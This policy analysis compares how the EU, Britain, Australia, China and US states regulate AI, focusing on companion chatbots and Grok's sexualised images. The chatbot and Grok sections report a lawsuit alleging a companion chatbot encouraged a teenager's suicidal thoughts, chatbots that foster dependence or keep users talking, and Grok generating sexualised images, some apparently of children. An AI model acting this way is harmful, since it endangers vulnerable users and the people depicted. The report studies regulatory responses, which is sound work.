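### Do the drafters favour large companies?

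AI model providers met the EU code's chairs without the other participants. The discussions were under Chatham House rules, which let people use what they hear but not say who said it. Outside the drafting process, chief executives from companies including Airbus and BNP Paribas urged Brussels to pause, Verdict reported.

The text became lighter in some respects. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk, and the final code has 12, though this may mostly reflect merging. The third draft also left out the key performance indicators that stakeholders had expected and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. A more significant change is that the final list of four systemic risks omits infringement of fundamental rights, which early drafts had included, as Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*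 notes. The Act still protects those rights, but companies that use the code as their checklist have less reason to look for violations.

The Commission responded to the worry about access by circulating minutes of the provider workshops to everyone in the process. The chairs also planned separate meetings with civil society groups and with companies that build on other firms' models, according to the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. These steps show that many people could comment, but not whose comments changed the text. The chairs of the safety chapter made a better point about size, which is that they wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Small companies therefore escape the heaviest commitments, provided the computing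 threshold does not expand to cover many more models.

In Britain, critics mainly complained that Ofcom had been too cautious. In *Ofcom publishes weakened Illegal Content Codes* (2025), Stephen Kinsella of the campaign group Clean Up the Internet called the final codes weaker than the drafts. The children's charity 5Rights Foundation argued in *Holes not fixed* that the codes fell short of what Parliament intended. Some respondents had suggested more than 60 additional measures, while others had objected that the drafts were too prescriptive and the costs too high.

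Ofcom responded that the first codes were a foundation and that it would add to them. In *Online Safety Act*, a December 2024 letter to parliamentary committees, its chief executive, Melanie Dawes (2024), said that Ofcom had already extended hash matching for child abuse images to smaller file-hosting services after the consultation. She also listed measures that Ofcom was considering for the next round, including hash matching for terrorist content and intimate images. Ofcom later adopted the measure on intimate images, but it took effect 653 days after the letter. Until then, a platform that followed the code's measures on illegal content could count as having met its legal duty without hash matching for intimate images.

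## Australia's eSafety Commissioner and its enforceable industry codes

Australia asks companies to write the first draft of its codes, whereas Ofcom writes Britain's and independent experts write the EU's. A single official, the eSafety Commissioner, then accepts the draft or imposes a binding rule instead. Two rounds of this procedure under the Online Safety Act 2021 have produced fifteen codes and two standards, some of which limit what chatbots may say to children. *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says that Australia is gaining a reputation as "the fastest e-regulator in the world". In November 2026 Australia's parliament voted to replace all the codes and standards.

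### Register or replace

eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) sets out most of the procedure:

1. *Request.* The Commissioner asks industry associations to draft a code. The Act divides the online industry into eight sections, including social media, search engines, app stores and hosting.
2. *Draft.* The associations write the code, consult the public and submit it.
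3. *Test.* The Commissioner must be satisfied that the draft provides "appropriate community safeguards" on matters of substantial relevance to the community. The test has no numerical threshold, so much depends on the Commissioner's judgement.
4. *Register or replace.* If the draft passes, the Commissioner registers it and it becomes enforceable. If it fails, the Commissioner can write an *industry standard* for that section.

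An Australian industry standard is a regulation, unlike the technical standards that set out China's chatbot tests. Companies have good reasons to avoid one. They lose control of the wording, and they can face a penalty for a breach straight away. Under a code, a company faces a penalty only if it ignores a direction to comply.

The maximum penalty is 30,000 penalty units for an individual (A$9.9 million at A$330 a unit) and five times that for a corporation (A$49.5 million). The Commissioner can also issue formal warnings and infringement notices, accept promises that a court can enforce, or ask a court for an injunction. The Federal Court can order a company to stop offering a service in Australia, but only if the company has failed to comply at least twice in 12 months and the service poses a significant risk to community safety.

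Even without a code, the Commissioner can issue notices requiring companies to explain how they protect users. Companies that ignore a notice risk fines of up to A$825,000 a day, AEI reports. The Commissioner sent such notices to four providers of companion chatbots in October 2025, more than four months before the codes on chatbots took effect.

### Why generative AI needed no new statute

The Act regulates material by what it shows or describes, using the national scheme that classifies films, publications and computer games. *Class 1* is mostly material that the scheme refuses to classify, such as child sexual abuse and advocacy of terrorism. *Class 2* is material for adults, such as pornography and high-impact violence. The scheme applies to both real and fake material, so an AI-generated picture of child abuse falls into the same class as a photograph of it.

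The Act also has a broad category, "designated internet services", for websites and apps that are neither social media nor messaging services. eSafety includes services that generate material with machine learning in this category. The 2024 standard for the category has specific rules for high-impact generative AI and for platforms that distribute AI models. It puts developers further up the supply chain in the lowest risk tier, so the heavier duties fall on whoever offers the product to users. Britain's Online Safety Act has no equally broad category.

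Industry associations had drafted a code for search engines before Microsoft and Google began building chatbots into search. On 1 June 2023 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, held back approval because the draft no longer matched the product, and asked for a new one that covered AI-generated results. She registered it on 12 September, 103 days later. The revision was to a draft, not a code already in force, but few legislatures could have adapted a text to a new product in that time.

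The codes and standards cover only restricted material, so a chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking until three in the morning without producing such material probably breaches none of them. A break reminder requirement like California's would be hard to fit into a system built on film classification.

### How long the two rounds took

In September 2021 the Commissioner advised industry to deal with the most harmful material first. The first round of codes therefore covered unlawful material, and the second covered age-restricted material, which is mostly legal for adults.

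| Rules | Industry asked | Registered | In force | Days, request to registration | Days, request to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five codes on unlawful material | 11 April 2022 | 16 June 2023 | 16 December 2023 | 431 | 614 |
| Search engine code on unlawful material | 11 April 2022 | 12 September 2023 | 12 March 2024 | 519 | 701 |
| Two standards on unlawful material | 11 April 2022 | 21 June 2024 | 22 December 2024 | 802 | 986 |
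| Three codes on age-restricted material | 1 July 2024 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 361 | 544 |
| Six codes on age-restricted material | 1 July 2024 | 9 September 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 435 | 616 |

The Commissioner's main leverage is the power to replace a weak draft code with her own standard, but this process is slow. In 2023 Inman Grant rejected the drafts for messaging services and designated internet services, mainly because they did too little to detect known child abuse material. The standards that replaced them took effect 372 days after the first five codes. Companies that submit a weak draft may therefore gain a year without a rule, although the eventual rule may be stricter.

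In the second round, no drafts had to be replaced with standards. Inman Grant registered three of the nine drafts in June 2025 and asked for stronger commitments in the other six, including on companion chatbots. She registered the rest 74 days later, a much shorter delay than replacing two drafts had caused in the first round.

About six months of each interval falls between registration and entry into force, when companies change their products. Some duties start later. According to eSafety's factsheet *Age-Restricted Material Codes*, search engines have until 27 June 2026 and app stores until 9 September 2026 to introduce some of their age checks.

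### Changing a code

The Act has no procedure for editing a registered code. To change one, an industry association must submit a complete replacement that passes the same test as the original, though it can skip public consultation if the differences are minor. Revisions therefore usually start with companies, which have little reason to propose a stricter code unless they expect the Commissioner to impose something worse.

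If the Commissioner finds that a code is deficient, the Commissioner can set a standard. eSafety says it may consider whether companies follow a code's optional measures when deciding whether the code is deficient. A company that ignores those measures does not breach the code by doing so, but it may help bring about a stricter rule. The Commissioner can also vary standards directly, without waiting for industry.

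### What can check the Commissioner

Parliament can cancel a standard written by the eSafety Commissioner, an appointed official. The Commissioner must table the standard, and either House can then disallow it if a member gives notice of a motion within 15 sitting days. Parliament has no such veto over the codes that companies write, including those on what chatbots may say to children.

A provider directed to comply with a code can ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to reconsider the direction. The tribunal decides whether the direction was the "correct and preferable" decision, so it can overrule the Commissioner's judgement, whereas a court mostly considers whether a decision was lawful. In July 2025 the tribunal used this kind of review to cancel a notice requiring X to remove a Canadian campaigner's post about an Australian transgender man, though that notice was issued under the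 Act's rules on abuse of adults, not under a code.

The Commissioner's best-known defeat came in the Federal Court. In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed service in Wakeley, a suburb of Sydney. The Commissioner ordered X to remove copies of the video. X blocked them for users in Australia, but the Commissioner wanted them hidden everywhere because Australians could get around the block with a VPN. The court granted a temporary order on 22 April but on 13 May refused to extend it. Justice Geoffrey Kennett reasoned that the Act required X to take reasonable steps, and that it was unreasonable for an Australian regulator to decide what people in other countries could see.

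The Commissioner dropped the case in June, and the video stayed available abroad. In practice, the ruling meant that a platform could usually satisfy a removal order by blocking the material in Australia. The ruling affects the codes less, because they protect only users in Australia and a company can give those users different settings. The court narrowed the Commissioner's reach in less than a month, much faster than Parliament or the statutory review.

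Australian ministers have less say over individual rules than British ministers do. The minister appoints the Commissioner and can give only general directions about how to do the job. AEI argues that the Commissioner is a public servant carrying out the government's high-profile policies rather than an independent regulator. The government does have influence through appointments, but it has little legal power over any particular code.

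The Act also required an independent review of how it was working. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*, the review found that the codes, standards and other tools had brought important protections but were "no longer sufficient". It recommended a general duty of care. According to the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), the government published its response on 14 April 2026. This was almost a year and a half after the reviewer had finished.

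### Is Australia the fastest online regulator?

The dates give limited support to the claim. The six codes that cover chatbots took 616 days from request to entry into force, while China's four AI regulations took an average of 253 days from public draft to entry into force. The Australian count includes drafting, which China does in private before its count begins. A fairer count starts in late October 2024, when industry associations published their second-round drafts, and gives about 14 months for the first three codes and 16 months for the other six. Ofcom took about the same time for its first codes.

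Australia had rules on companion chatbots early mainly because it started work early. It already had a broad statute when ChatGPT appeared, and the Commissioner asked for the second round of codes in July 2024, before most governments had begun to write rules on these chatbots. The chatbot codes took effect four months before China's companion rules, even though Australia's procedure was slower. The Commissioner also enforced the standards fairly quickly, using one in September 2025, less than nine months after they took effect, against a British company whose service made fake nude images.

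Some critics think Australia acted before it had good reason to. AEI notes that evidence on chatbot use and harm in Australia is limited. At the launch of a review of bullying, the education minister warned that chatbots were telling children to kill themselves, but the review did not mention chatbots. The criticism of the evidence is fair, but waiting for local evidence would have meant waiting until many more children used chatbots, which is the Collingridge dilemma again. Australia is weaker at correcting an early guess, since each change needs a whole new code.

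#### One official's discretion

Inman Grant has held the post for ten years, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. In both rounds, she decided what counted as an appropriate safeguard, rejected or registered the drafts, and led their enforcement. By the second round, industry knew what she would accept, which helps to explain why it went more smoothly. A new Commissioner could interpret "appropriate" quite differently without any change in the law.

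The tribunal reviews individual directions but not the Commissioner's general approach. The Institute of Public Affairs' *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* complains of "regulatory fishing expeditions" under the separate rule that keeps under-16s off social media. The government has considered dividing the Commissioner's responsibility. In October 2026, *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reported that several people might replace the single Commissioner and described Inman Grant as outgoing.

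#### Rules written by the companies

Inman Grant said the 2025 codes adopted some good practices major platforms already followed, as critics of industry drafting would expect. A code based on what large companies already do costs them little, while small competitors may have to build the same systems from scratch. But she also called the codes a "significant lift" in responsibilities, and her rejection of two drafts in the first round shows that the test is not a formality.

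The Commissioner's own standards needed correction too. The drafts alarmed Apple and providers of encrypted messaging, who feared they would have to scan private messages. The final standards did not require companies to build weaknesses into their encryption. The companies' technical knowledge improved the standards, so leaving them out of the drafting would also have had a drawback.

#### Age checks

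Under the codes, pornography sites and some AI services must do more than ask users to click a button saying they are over 18. eSafety says the codes do not require government identity documents or any particular method of checking age. According to its March 2026 press release, *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, the method must be accurate, robust, fair and reliable, and must comply with privacy law.

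That flexibility helps the rule last as technology changes, but companies face an awkward choice. Software that estimates age from a face cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. A strict limit will send many young adults to a second check, probably with an identity document, while a loose one will let older teenagers through. Either way, adults give up some privacy to use a legal service. eSafety treats this as reasonable, much like showing identification in a bar, although a bar does not usually keep a record of the visit.

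### The digital duty of care

The bill to replace the codes moved quickly once the government had drafted it. The government published the draft on 8 September 2026 and took comments until 22 September. The opposition complained in Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that the draft gave the minister too much power. The communications minister, Anika Wells, reduced that power in the October version, according to The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026). A Senate committee reported on 20 November. The government made a deal with the Greens on 24 November, and the bill passed the next day, by 97 votes to 43 in the House and 36 to 23 in the Senate (ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026)).

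The statute went from draft to passage in 78 days, while the chatbot codes took 435 days to write and register. The statute was faster partly because the government had been preparing it for two years and gave the public only two weeks to comment on a complicated bill. It also leaves more of the detail for later.

A new Australian law requires online services, including AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable risks before anyone is harmed. It also lets people sue over harm, a right the Greens won in negotiations. The maximum fine is 5 per cent of worldwide revenue or A$109 million, whichever is greater, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026).

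The duty takes effect in about a year. The Australian Government's September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would repeal the register-or-replace procedure at the same time. If the final Act follows the draft, the chatbot codes will have lasted about 20 months and the first codes almost four years. The government planned to incorporate the codes' requirements into the duty during the transition, according to Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws*.

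Companies have complained mainly that the law is vague. DIGI, an industry group that helped draft the codes, said the law left businesses unclear on how to comply. Johnson and Ambrose (2026), in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, objected to its broad definitions and warned that unchecked enforcement power threatened encryption. Both groups speak largely for technology companies, but Chinese chatbot providers also struggled with unclear rules in autumn 2023. Australia could avoid this problem by publishing detailed guidance well before the duty begins.

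The new law may not last either. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election, which could come within months of the duty taking effect.

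## Two harms compared across countries: companion chatbots and sexualised images

Governments seldom regulate the same harm at the same time, so comparing their speed often means comparing different problems. Companion chatbots and AI-made sexual images allow a fairer comparison because several governments dealt with each of them within about two years, some by writing new rules and others by using existing powers.

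### Who regulated companion chatbots first

In October 2024 the mother of a Florida teenager who had killed himself sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters. She alleged that her son had become deeply attached to one of the characters and that it had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese policy circles often cite the case, although no incident in China had attracted as much publicity. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that an official commentary also mentioned the lawsuits against Character.AI when the CAC published its draft measures on human-like AI. The Florida lawsuit is therefore a reasonable common starting point for measuring how quickly governments responded.

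| | New York | California | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal start | Part of the 2025 state budget | Bill, 30 January 2025 | Request to industry, 1 July 2024 | Public draft, 27 December 2025 |
| Adopted | 9 May 2025 | 13 October 2025 | 9 September 2025 | 10 April 2026 |
| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Early official action against a provider | Left to the attorney general | Left mainly to private lawsuits | Legal notices, 16 October 2025, under older powers | Summons, June 2025, under older rules |

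New York had the first dedicated rule in force and China the last. The ranking changes with the starting point:

| Days counted | New York | California | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the Florida lawsuit (22 October 2024) to entry into force | 379 | 436 | 503 | 631 |
| From formal start to entry into force | No separate bill | 336 | 616 | 200 |
| From adoption to entry into force | 180 | 80 | 181 | 96 |

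The first row would matter most to a parent worried about chatbots, and there China trails Australia by more than four months. The comparison is a little unfair to China, which had no particular reason to react to a death in Florida. But Chinese officials knew about the risk well before they published a draft. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body listed dependence on human-like AI among the dangers in its safety framework, and the binding rule took effect ten months later.

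China could also claim to have been first, because its 2023 rules on generative AI, which took effect 14 months before the Florida lawsuit, included a call to combat addiction. Singer and Sheehan describe that call as vague and say no details or enforcement followed, so it is weak evidence of speed. If general duties count, Italy acted even earlier. In February 2023 its data protection authority used European privacy law to stop the companion app Replika from processing Italians' data, and it later fined the company behind it €5 million.

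Officials in China and Australia also acted against particular companies before their new rules took effect. In June 2025, a year before the 2026 measures, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the company behind the chat app Zhumengdao over vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

Australia has since voted to replace its codes, while China's measures had not changed by December 2026.

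### What the rules require

The four sets of rules have the same aim but differ in whom they protect.

| | China | Australia | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | After every two hours of continuous use, to watch the time | None | At least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human | At least every three hours for known minors, that it is not human and to take a break |
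| User in crisis | Help, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Limits on children's access to self-harm material | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service |
| Minors | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent for other companion services under 14 | Age checks for sexual and other restricted material | No separate rule | Limits on sexual content |
| Maximum penalty | 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) and suspension | A$49.5 million | US$15,000 a day | Damages of at least US$1,000 per violation |
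| Enforcer | CAC and other ministries | eSafety Commissioner | Attorney general | Injured users |

China's highest fine equals two days of fines in New York. The bigger threat to a Chinese company is that officials can suspend its service. App stores must also check a provider's safety assessment and filings before they list its app, so a company that skips the paperwork could lose its customers without being fined.

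California requires the reminder only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so a company that never checks ages has less to do. China closes this gap by requiring providers to take effective steps to identify minors, though this somewhat reduces everyone's privacy. Sixth Tone reports that several Chinese chatbots began asking users to verify their identity after the measures took effect.

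Article 18 of the Chinese rules, in City-Yuwa's translation, gives providers two duties. They must use a pop-up or similar alert to tell users who show signs of dependence that the content comes from AI, and they must remind any user of the time after every two hours of continuous use. The reminder therefore covers more people than some summaries suggest, including Sixth Tone's, which describes it as a duty towards users who seem addicted.

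China's measures also let users copy or delete their chat histories and end a conversation with a button, a voice command or a keyword. The chatbot must not keep talking to stop them from leaving. That last rule applies directly to a chatbot's conduct, and users of companion apps in any country might want it.

The larger difference is in how the rules work. China prescribes particular steps and relies on officials to check them. California sets some requirements but leaves companies to decide how to prevent self-harm, and injured users can sue. Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work best for continuing harm to individuals, and technical requirements for larger threats. They noted in February 2026 that nobody had tested either approach at scale.

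#### Australia moves towards the Chinese position

Australia's codes do little about emotional dependence. On 28 October 2026 the House of Representatives amended the digital duty of care bill to cover it. Independent MP Kate Chaney's amendment adds AI chatbots to the list of harms if they both simulate emotional intimacy and foster a child's dependence "in place of human relationships", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had said the night before that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be a wake-up call for parliament.

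Telecompaper notes that the amendment does not ban children from using chatbots. The restriction would probably apply only to chatbots that meet both conditions, so an affectionate tutor that sends a child back to classmates might be acceptable. China's measures ban virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18, whether or not a particular child has become dependent. The Chinese rule is easier to enforce, but the Australian one leaves room for services that may help some children.

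Some evidence supports these worries, but it is thin. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center, more than 20 per cent said they "only wanted to chat with AI" and not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). That answer could reflect a passing mood or a lasting habit, and the survey cannot show whether chatbots made children withdraw or attracted children who were already withdrawn.

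### What China changed between draft and final text

The CAC rewrote much of the text in the 75 days between the end of the consultation and adoption.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | April 2026 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users | Only sustained emotional interaction; customer service, question answering, work, study and research tools exempt if they do not involve it |
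| User threatens suicide or self-harm | A human operator takes over the conversation | The provider must help, but need not put a human in the conversation |
| Monitoring | Provider assesses users' emotions and degree of dependence | Provider identifies safety risks and responds to distress or dependence it discovers |
| Two-hour reminder | To stop using the service for a while | To watch the time spent |
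| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | Virtual partners and relatives banned |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and safety warnings |
| Deleting a minor's chat history | Guardian may demand it | Guardian's right removed |
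| Fines | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

Most of these changes eased the rules for companies. The change on training data probably mattered most. Nearly all Chinese consumer AI products trained on users' conversations unless they opted out, and Geopolitechs predicted that a general duty to obtain separate consent would make such data almost impossible to get. Singer and Sheehan had expected the CAC to soften or drop that clause. The final version still has some force, because conversations with a companion often include health or other sensitive details. The law firm Han Kun advises that companies may have to change their opt-out systems (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*).

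The CAC had good reasons to drop the human takeover requirement. Suppose 5 million people use an app in a day and one in 2,000 mentions self-harm. The company would have to send staff into 2,500 private conversations that day, and do it quickly. Jeremy Daum, a scholar whom Singer and Sheehan cite, also warned that a stranger's sudden arrival could make a user's distress worse. But the replacement rule, which requires the provider to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user is in clear danger, could harm a teenager whose distress is about a parent.

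The final text became stricter in two ways. It barred minors from virtual partners and relatives altogether, and the CAC added fines, whereas it had removed them from the generative AI rules in 2023. A possible reason for the ban appears in a *People's Daily* commentary, which complained that many apps' existing modes for minors were a formality because the companies did not require identity checks and teenagers could easily get around them.

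#### When does a chatbot become a companion?

The scope of the measures now depends mainly on the word "sustained". Duan and colleagues call it the key distinction, since the measures cover long-term companionship but not a single exchange with a customer service bot. Many real uses lie between the two. For example, a student might ask a general chatbot for help with algebra every evening and, some weeks later, begin to talk about a divorce at home.

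Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to draft Chinese standards, proposed a test while the draft was under revision. An interaction would count as emotional if it met two of three conditions:

- the system is actively recognising the user's emotions;
- what it recognises affects its answers;
- it replies in a "structured empathetic style".

The student's chatbot would meet this test on the night the student first discussed the divorce if it detected the student's distress and changed its answers in response. The final measures would probably apply only if the conversations also continued. A test like Hong's fits general chatbots better than a list of product types does, but providers would have to monitor users' emotions to find out whether the rule applies to them.

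Some Chinese scholars still find the final text too loose. Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that its main concepts need clearer definitions and that it identifies vulnerable users by a single standard. They propose also considering users' mental state. The measures single out minors and older people, so a lonely 30-year-old with depression gets only the general protections.

### What the providers did

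#### China: withdrawal within days

The companies that run China's largest chatbots removed the features at issue at about the time the measures took effect. Tencent removed the companion service from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June 2026. ByteDance announced on 3 July that Doubao's custom agents would go offline on 15 July. Alibaba announced the next day that Qwen would disable human-like and user-made agents on 10 July and other agent functions by 15 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*.

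The companies withdrew more than the measures required. Users of Doubao and Qwen had built tutors and assistants with the same tools they used to make virtual partners. The measures exempt study and work tools that do not involve sustained emotional interaction, but sorting millions of user-made characters into exempt and regulated ones would have been expensive, and removing them all was simpler. The short deadline and the lack of a definition for a central term probably encouraged that choice.

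Some users grieved the loss of their companions. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days when the service ended (Fu (2026), in *‘I still miss him’*). Others tried to recreate their companions in other apps by uploading their chat histories, or urged people to phone the authorities and the companies to complain. Doubao gave users until 15 October to retrieve their data. The final measures require providers to give notice before they close a service, but do not set a minimum notice period.

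After the withdrawals, some users switched services rather than giving up companion chatbots. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its app for AI characters, and other chatbots reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen. Users may be safer than before if these smaller services check ages and handle crises properly. Otherwise, the measures may have moved the most attached users from companies with large safety teams to companies without them. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, doubts that the rules will hold back companion services much, because companies are working on alternatives.

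#### Australia: answers to legal notices

In Australia the changes began on 16 October 2025, when the eSafety Commissioner sent notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children from sexual conversations, suicidal content and other harms. Character.AI alone had nearly 160,000 monthly users in the country, according to eSafety.

In March 2026 the Commissioner reported that none of the four services had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings or on users declaring their own age, so children could reach features meant for adults. eSafety also found that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi had weak arrangements for directing users who mentioned self-harm to help.

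By then the companies had begun to change, as eSafety reports:

| Provider | Change after the notice |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | Introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026; removed chat from its version for under-18s |
| Chub AI | Withdrew from Australia |
| Chai | Ended free access to its companions and required a subscription |
| Nomi | Promised further age checks |

According to Digital Policy Alert, Character.AI told the Commissioner that its improvements also included a system to analyse the sentiment of conversations. A subscription is a poor age check, since a teenager may have a bank card, but it keeps out some children. eSafety counted Chub AI's departure as a positive development, though, as in China, a determined user could probably still find the service or a similar one.

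The notices therefore gave companies a reason to act months before the chatbot codes bound them.

### Rules or lawsuits?

It is unclear whether a rule led Character.AI to announce, on 29 October 2025, that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. The announcement came 16 days after California's governor signed the state's companion law and 13 days after the Australian notice. But the company had also been facing the Florida lawsuit for a year, and the United States Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies in September.

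Where each company made changes helps to separate these causes. Character.AI ended the chats for minors everywhere, which suggests that the American lawsuits and inquiry mattered more than the regulator in Australia, where the company has a small share of its users. Its age checks specifically for Australians point to the Commissioner's notice or the approaching codes. Chub AI's departure is the clearest effect of Australian regulation, because the company blocked only that country. In China, the timing of the withdrawals and the absence of a comparable wave of lawsuits suggest that the measures were the main cause, although Doubao publicly cited only adjustments to its product.

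Lawsuits had already shifted the law by the time most of these rules took effect. In May 2025 the judge in the Florida case refused to dismiss it. She did not accept at that stage that a chatbot's words are automatically protected by the constitutional right to free speech, and she allowed product liability claims over defects in the app's design. Companies with similar products could then expect to face a jury. The ruling came seven months after the suit was filed, which was less time than California needed to pass its law.

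OpenAI acted even sooner after a lawsuit. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, sued it in August 2025 over his suicide, and the company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT about a month later, when no American law on companion chatbots was in force.

Lawsuits are a poor substitute for rules in other ways. The parties to the Florida case settled, so no jury decided what makes a companion chatbot safe, and other companies have no standard to follow. Families can also sue only after a serious harm. Courts can put pressure on a company quickly, but a rule on reminders or age checks protects users whose families never go to court.

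### Sexualised images made with Grok

The second harm, sexualised images, spread much faster. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, which also owns X. In late December 2025 X made it easy for users to have Grok edit pictures that other people had posted. Many users asked for images of women in bikinis or less, and some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

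| Date in 2026 | What governments did | What X did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Malaysia's communications regulator sent X a notice | |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself | |
| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok | |
| 9 January | | Limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocked Grok | |
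| 11 January | Malaysia blocked Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announced an investigation | Announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing |
| 16 January | California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | |
| 23 January | Malaysia restored access | |
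| 26 January | The Commission opened a formal investigation | |
| 1 February | Indonesia restored access under conditions | |

X made its main product change nine days after Ofcom first contacted it, before any regulator had reached a final decision and without a new statute. Several governments applied pressure in the same fortnight, alongside a public outcry, so it is impossible to tell which of them prompted the change. X also said it would block Grok from generating sexualised images of real people in places where they were illegal. National law therefore affected what the product did, and countries without a suitable law got less protection.

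#### Where existing duties were enough

Britain, the EU and California could all open cases under laws already in force. Ofcom relied on the Online Safety Act, which since March 2025 had required platforms to deal with illegal intimate images. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, under which the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create. California's attorney general cited existing state laws, including those on sexual deepfakes. Australia's eSafety Commissioner could already order the removal of intimate images posted without consent, and wrote to X in January about its safeguards.

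Indonesia and Malaysia, which both elect their governments, acted most forcefully. Their regulators had broad powers to block online services and needed neither a new law nor a long investigation. The blocks lasted 22 days in Indonesia and 12 in Malaysia, and they also cut off Grok users who had done nothing wrong. In this case speed came from powers officials already held, which a democracy could give its officials too.

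A case that opens quickly can still take years to finish. The Commission began an earlier investigation of X in December 2023 and did not fine it until December 2025. An announced fix may also be incomplete. Reuters reporters found in early February that Grok would sometimes still produce sexualised images, even when they told it that the person shown did not consent.

#### Where governments needed new law

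The British rules had two gaps, one of which concerned the person asking for the image. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already a crime, but creating one was not yet. Parliament had approved a creation offence in June 2025, but the government did not bring it into force until 6 February 2026, 232 days after the act became law and less than four weeks after ministers promised to hurry. Parliament had voted long before the scandal, so the government was responsible for most of the delay.

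The other gap concerned the chatbot. Ofcom could investigate X because people share posts there, but it said the Online Safety Act did not let it investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images. In February the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

Australia also changed its law after the scandal. The act it passed in November lets the eSafety Commissioner issue removal and blocking notices against "nudification" apps and websites, which make fake nude pictures, and those powers are now in effect, according to Telecompaper. They cover services "predominantly designed or used" for making such pictures. Most people use Grok for other things, so the new powers would probably not cover it. The Commissioner would then have to rely on the older removal powers and the codes and standards until the duty of care begins.

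China has no directly comparable case, because xAI does not offer Grok there. In early April 2026, however, the CAC published draft rules on "digital virtual humans", AI-made characters with a human appearance or voice. According to Duan and colleagues, the draft would require a provider to get a person's separate consent before using sensitive personal data, such as their face, to build a character, and to delete the character if the person withdrew consent. It would also ban using a character to degrade the person it resembles. The consultation closed on 6 May, so China was still consulting on rules against the misuse of a person's likeness about four months after X changed Grok, although its older rules on deep synthesis partly overlapped with the draft.

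## What studies of policy diffusion show about speed

Copying a finished rule is usually quicker than drafting a new one, so a government's speed depends partly on what others have already done. *Policy diffusion* is the process by which one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. It helped produce a burst of American state laws on companion chatbots in 2026. Political scientists have studied diffusion for decades, and the COVID-19 pandemic gave them unusually good data because almost every government faced the same decisions within a few weeks. Their studies of the pandemic are also the largest test of whether democracies act more slowly than authoritarian governments.

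### Four reasons to copy

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, examined when the 675 largest US cities adopted three kinds of smoking restriction between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence that the restrictions spread in four ways:

- *Learning*: officials see that a policy has worked elsewhere and adopt it for that reason.
- *Economic competition*: officials consider what they might lose to their neighbours. A town may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can easily drive to the next town.
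- *Imitation*: officials copy a government they want to resemble, without thinking much about the consequences. Shipan and Volden tested this by checking whether cities followed their nearest larger neighbour.
- *Coercion*: a higher level of government applies pressure or overrides local decisions. Some US states barred cities from passing stricter smoking laws than their own, which the tobacco industry had lobbied for.

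Imitation had a shorter-lived effect than the other three mechanisms of diffusion. Larger cities were better at learning from others, worried less about losing business and were less likely to imitate.

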